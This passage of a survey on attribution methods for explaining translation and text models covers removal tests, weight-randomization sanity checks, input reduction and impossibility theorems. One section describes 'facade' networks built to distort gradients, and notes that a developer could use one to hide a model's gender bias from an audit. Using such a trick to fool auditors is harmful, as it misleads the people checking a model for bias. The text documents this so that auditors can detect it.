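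Deleting words usually gave higher win rates than replacing them on short texts, but lower ones on long film reviews, so neither method is consistently stricter. Masking gave results very different from both. For example, for GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with an unknown-word token.

Comparison with random selections also revealed failures that would not be visible from a raw score, since removing most of a text nearly always affects the prediction. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random, and most of these used gradient scores.

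Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. They found no correlation for three models, although with about 400 texts per model they could have missed a weak one. This supports the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, and is a reason not to use human labels in place of a test on the model.

They recommend reporting at least two kinds of removal and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the attribution. This precaution should matter at least as much in translation, because a translation model that has lost 80% of the source can't translate most of it, whereas a classifier can often recognize a positive review from two adjectives.

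### Comparing the rankings

The table brings together the main comparisons, including two described earlier. "Best" and "last" refer only to the methods in each comparison.

| Test | Methods compared | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER, Li and colleagues (2020) | Prediction difference, gradient norm, attention, gradient times embedding | Prediction difference | Gradient times embedding |
| Proxy model's perplexity, Li and colleagues (2020) | The same four | Prediction difference | Gradient times embedding |
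| BLEU after altering important source words, He and colleagues | Integrated gradients, attention, erasure, random words | Integrated gradients; erasure when masking one word | Random words |
| Student's BLEU, maps in the encoder | Eight, including attention, value zeroing and six gradient-based methods | Value zeroing or attention | GradientSHAP |
| Student's BLEU, maps in the decoder's attention to the source | The same eight | Differs by language | Attention or GradientSHAP |
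| Consistency, Transformer language model | Gradient times embedding, with and without SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Usually unsmoothed gradient times embedding |
| Win rate against random selections, classifiers | Attention, gradient | Differs by model, task and removal | Differs |

Some of the apparent disagreements arise because the studies tested different methods. Li and colleagues found prediction difference best on both of their measures, and value zeroing was always among the top two attribution methods when students received maps in the encoder, but no study compared the two directly. Neither the proxy test nor the student tests included SmoothGrad. No study has compared prediction difference, value zeroing, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on the same translation model.

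Both tests compared attention with the gradient norm, but their results conflict. The proxy test ranked the gradient norm higher, while students learned far more from attention maps in the encoder. A proxy gets only the top source word and the top prefix word, so it learns almost nothing from the source if attention scores the full stop highest, whereas a student gets the whole map and can still use the smaller scores on other words. This is probably why mBART's attention maps were useful even though they concentrated on the last token.

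The two studies also rank attention and integrated gradients differently. He and colleagues found that altering the words ranked highest by integrated gradients damaged translations more, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that attention maps helped students more. He and colleagues took attention from the last layer alone, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged it over all layers. He and colleagues also asked a different question, namely which source words matter for the sentence as a whole. A method can identify those words correctly even if it links them to the wrong parts of the translation.

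The performance of gradient times embedding depends mainly on SmoothGrad. The score came last on Transformers in both AER and the proxy test when used without SmoothGrad, but it was the most consistent on a Transformer language model when used with it. That result may not hold for a Transformer of another size, because the quality of the attributions changed without a clear pattern when Ding and Koehn varied the depth and width of their Transformers. They advise researchers to repeat the tests on the exact model they want to explain.

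## General limits of attribution scores as evidence about a model

Repeating tests on the model under study can show which attribution method works best for that model, but some problems affect whole families of methods. Researchers have demonstrated these problems mostly on image classifiers, text classifiers and question-answering systems, and rarely on translation models. Some of the theorems are general enough to cover translation, but the experimental results apply to it only by analogy.

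### Scrambling the model's weights

An attribution that describes a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers meet this requirement. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from a properly trained network.

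Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using any model. The equivalent in translation is fast-align, which aligns words without using the translation model. A map can therefore look right without depending on the model.

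In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier version of the work, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded that networks with random weights produce much the same explanations as trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to the analysis ignoring the signs of the scores and counting black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, the same as the reference input, so they score zero for any network and make any two maps look alike.

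When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the rank correlation between the trained network's maps and the random network's fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives about the same correlation, 0.42. When they restored the signs, the correlation between the networks' maps fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that a person can still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of layers are randomized, although the signed ranking of the pixels no longer agrees with the original.

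Other critics object to the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so even an untrained network may highlight the right pixels. They built images with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one object determined the label. Guided BackProp passed the test on these images because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

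One sanity check for attribution methods randomizes a model's weights from the top layer down and rewards methods whose maps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise scores very well on this test, because two random maps never resemble each other. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers ignore part of the image, a faithful map should ignore that part both before and after randomization. The test can therefore detect a method that doesn't depend on the weights, but it can't rank the methods that do.

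### The same test on text

The results for text classifiers depend on which attribution score is used. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that integrated gradients maps of a BERT sentiment classifier changed as soon as they randomized the top layer. They explain the contrast with images by the extra step of summing the scores for all the numbers in an embedding, which cancels most of the pattern from the embedding itself.

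The main evidence is that the median similarity between old and new maps was close to zero, but this does not show that the maps' pattern changed. A random final layer is as likely to reverse the classifier's ranking of the classes as to keep it, and a reversal flips the sign of every score. Maps that kept their pattern but flipped sign half the time would also have a median similarity near zero.

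In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared the top-scoring 25% of words in attribution maps from pairs of models. They paired each trained classifier first with an equally good one trained from a different random initialization, and then with a copy whose layers above the pretrained encoder had random weights. The table gives the percentage overlap between the two sets of words, averaged over four models and four datasets. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

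| Method | Equally good classifier | Classifier with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

By this measure, the gradient norm doesn't distinguish a working classifier from a broken one. All three gradient methods in the table discard the sign, and the pretrained encoder was still intact in the broken copies, so their scores may mostly reflect how strongly the encoder responds to each word. KernelSHAP scores, which depend on the classifier's predictions, changed far more.

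Removal methods can fail too. When Pham and colleagues randomized a classifier's final layer, the size of scores based on plausible replacements changed about 1.5 times less than the size of scores based on deletion.

Nobody appears to have run a randomization test on a translation model. Such a test would be most useful for studies that rely on gradient norms, such as Hackenbuchner and colleagues' work on gender. If the same "trigger words" still scored highest after the decoder's weights were randomized, their scores would be weak evidence of how the model chooses a gender.

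### Predictions that survive nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that when they removed the words an attribution method ranked as unimportant, the remaining words often made no sense, even though they were supposed to be the important ones. In their procedure, called input reduction, they repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient times embedding as long as the prediction stayed the same, and searched over several orders of removal to find even shorter inputs.

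One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short text. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions averaged 2.3 words, both for texts and for images. In a task on the logical relation between two sentences, the second sentence was reduced to 1.5 words on average. When people were given the reduced inputs, their score on questions about texts fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on questions about images fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

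Feng and colleagues mainly blame the models, which are overconfident because they were not trained to give low confidence on meaningless inputs. In another example, the text describes where two football teams practised, and the question is about the Broncos. "Broncos" has the lowest score of any word in the question, and the model is just as confident when it is removed. The low score is accurate, since the model makes little use of a word that a person would need to answer the question.

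A more serious problem is that removing words changes the scores of the words that remain. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only a low-scoring word had been removed. The scores describe the model's response to one exact input, so a reader can't assume that the ranking holds for a slightly shorter sentence.

Feng and colleagues partly fixed this problem by training the models further to be unsure about reduced inputs. The average reduced question about a text then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Image classifiers can have the same problem. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found some that made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked.

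A model can't produce the same full translation after most source words are removed, but its prediction of one target word may stay the same. For example, it may still rank "bench" first after "He is sitting on the" when most of the German sentence is gone. That would be reasonable, because the target prefix is legitimate evidence. A fair version of the experiment would use words that can't be predicted from the prefix, such as names and numbers, or shorten the prefix as well.

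### Models with misleading gradients

Two models can make the same predictions and have very different gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, produced such pairs on purpose. They trained a small second network, the facade, to have large gradients on the first word of the input while rating all possible answers about equally. They then added its output to that of the original model:

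$$\tilde{f}(y \mid x) = f(y \mid x) + g(y \mid x)$$

The facade $g$ adds roughly the same amount to each answer, so it hardly affects which one the model predicts. The combined model gave the same prediction as the original for 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs. But the combined model's gradient is also the sum of the two models' gradients, and the facade's is so much larger that it dominates the sum. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the first word had the highest score, before and after adding the facade.

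| Task | Gradient times embedding | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Relations between sentences | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Professions from biographies | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

Integrated gradients were mostly unaffected, which Wang and colleagues credit to implementation invariance, since the two models' outputs are nearly the same. But when they also trained the original review classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of reviews.

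A developer who wants to pass an audit could use a facade to hide a model's bias. The biography classifier relied partly on gender to tell surgeons from physicians, and the facade hid this. A translation company could in principle hide a gender bias the same way, although Wang and colleagues didn't try it on translation. An auditor can avoid depending on gradients by replacing words and reading the new translations. But the altered sentences should look ordinary, because other researchers have fooled LIME, which also relies only on outputs.

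Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same problem. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients maps for two equally good classifiers shared only 56% of their top words. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, reports an average correlation of 0.52 between maps from models that differed only in their random seeds.

Differences between two models' attribution maps aren't necessarily errors, since the models may rely on different cues. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A map from one training run is therefore weak evidence about what translation models do in general.

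### The impossibility theorems

The best-known theoretical result, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), covers the methods with the most attractive mathematical properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the reference (or from the average output, if there are many references). It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

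The theorem is about questions of the form "what happens to the output if this input changes a little?" Suppose that a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases, and has only the attribution scores to go by. The argument has three steps:

1. Pick any behaviour near the real input, such as rising, and any score.
2. Build a model that behaves this way near the real input, and bend it further away until its output at the reference produces the chosen score. Even fairly simple neural networks can do this.
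3. Build a second model that falls near the real input but has the same score. No rule based on the score can distinguish the two.

Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case chances of being right about falling and about rising models. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss is right half the time about each, so it already reaches this limit.

Models with a single input show how this works. The reference input is 0 and the real input is 1. Each model's output follows straight lines between the values in the table, and the last line continues beyond 1.

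| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

When a model has only one input, every complete method assigns that input the whole change in output from the reference, so the input scores 0.4 in models A, B and C. But a small increase in the input raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Model D behaves exactly like A near the real input, but its input scores zero. For methods that are also linear, the example extends to longer inputs, because other words that add their own separate amounts to the output don't affect this word's score.

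The gradient gives the correct answer for all four models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can if the change to the input is small enough, so on this question the simpler method does better than the more sophisticated ones. That guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

Because models like B and D may seem contrived, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ at least a quarter of the time (for suitable references). They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested how well the scores could be used to tell whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost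 every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the images.

None of this shows that a particular integrated gradients map of a translation is wrong. He et al. found that altering the words integrated gradients ranked highest damaged translations more than altering random words, so the scores contained real information about those models. The theorem shows that the scores alone can't justify that conclusion, which required testing what happened when the words were altered.

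Agreement between attribution methods doesn't establish that their scores describe the model accurately. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so SHAP and integrated gradients may agree simply because they share assumptions.

### Which translation questions escape

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the concrete question and then query the model directly. In translation this is often easy:

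| Question about "Er sitzt auf der Bank" | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does removing "sitzt" make "bench" less likely? | Two model runs |
| How much does the whole source raise the probability of "bench", compared with zeros? | Two model runs, or the sum of the integrated gradients scores |
| Would a tiny change to the embedding of "sitzt" matter? | The gradient |
| What would the model write if "sitzt" were "steht" (stands)? | Running the model with "steht" |

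The theorem does not apply when prediction difference is used to find the effect of removing a word, because the method measures that effect directly by querying the model. The answer is exact for the chosen way of removing the word, even if the resulting input is unnatural. Inferring the effect from a complete score is less safe. In the earlier example with two redundant cues, "Park" had a Shapley value of 0.40, but removing it changed the probability of "bench" by only 0.02.

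The question about "steht" can't be answered from any attribution score, even prediction difference, because the output without a verb doesn't determine the output with a different verb. This matters for studies of bias, where the natural question is often what the model would have done with "clever" in place of "charming".

The cost of direct queries depends on how broad the question is. For a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance that $n$ random queries detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ when one input moves by up to $\delta$:

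$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries detect it 92% of the time. If ten inputs can change together, detecting it 90% of the time takes about 20,000 queries. Trying every word of a 30,000-word vocabulary in each position of a 20-word sentence would take 600,000 runs, whereas comparing "sitzt" with "steht" takes two.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to gradients in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that a gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, since a function can have a given slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. A gradient becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature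 are known to be small. They study tabular data, but the erratic gradients of unsmoothed Transformers suggest that translation models don't meet this condition.

### Locating an input and explaining a computation

Even a perfectly faithful score shows only which source words influenced the output, not how the model used them. If "sitzt" strongly raises the probability of "bench", the model may have used the verb to work out which meaning of "Bank" applies, or it may have memorized "sitzt auf der Bank" as a phrase with a fixed translation. The score could be 0.30 in both cases, but the two models would behave differently on "Er ruht auf der Bank" (he is resting on the bench).

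An attribution score doesn't identify which property of an input the model used. *Signal or noise?* notes that when a map highlights the T-wave in an electrocardiogram, the network may be using the wave's height, its shape or the length of an interval that ends with it. Similarly, a German noun has a meaning, a number, a gender and a position, but receives one score for all of them.

An input can also get a high score when it is unrelated to the answer. Suppose a model has to recover a signal of 5 from two inputs. The first is the signal plus noise, 5 + 2 = 7, and the second is the noise alone, 2. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so gradient times input gives scores of 7 and −2, although the second input on its own carries no information about the signal. The scores are faithful, since the model does use the second input, but it uses it only to remove the noise from the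 first. The negative score therefore doesn't mean that the second input is evidence against the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to such inputs.

Researchers can also look for the computation by attributing predictions to parts of the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores components such as attention heads on tasks including subject–verb agreement and arithmetic. This narrows down where a computation happens, but researchers still have to interpret the list of important heads. A simple experiment on the input may be more useful for deciding between the two explanations of "sitzt". If the translation still contains "bench" when "ruht", "schläft" (sleeps) or "wartet" (waits) replaces the verb, a memorized phrase becomes an unlikely explanation.

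### The case for using scores anyway

The best defence of attribution scores is that they help choose experiments with little computation. Testing 50 replacements for every word of a 20-word sentence takes 1,000 model runs. If a map narrows the search to three words, 150 runs are enough. In the SOCRAT experiment, for example, the scores suggested a link between "However" and "tu", which a removal then confirmed.

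Several critics accept this use. Günther and colleagues write that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem for exploring data or debugging code, but are a problem in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on them. Ding and Koehn also advise testing the scores first rather than abandoning them.

A researcher who tests only high-scoring words will never find an influential word with a low score, such as one of two redundant cues. Also testing a few random low-scoring words and some pairs of words would show how much the attribution map misses. It would also guard against maps that are worse than chance, which do occur. In Basu and Chakraborty's sentiment tests, attention beat only 15.8% of random selections in GPT-2 on French text, but 82.7% in Qwen 2.5 on German text.

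Another option is to publish the limits along with the scores, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose for decisions about people in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Their example card includes advice to a rejected loan applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, with the caveats that this holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account and that a change of job may alter the decision. A card for a translation might state that "sitzt" stays in the top two for all three reference inputs tried, and that replacing it with "steht" leaves "bench" in the translation.

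Evidence from outside translation casts doubt on whether attribution maps help the people who read them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants failed to identify defective image classifiers from attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. Translators might do better, because they can read both languages and check a suspicious word themselves. A study could test this by giving translators real maps, random maps or no maps, then counting the errors each group corrects and the correct words it changes by mistake. The random-map group is essential because any highlighting may make people read more carefully.
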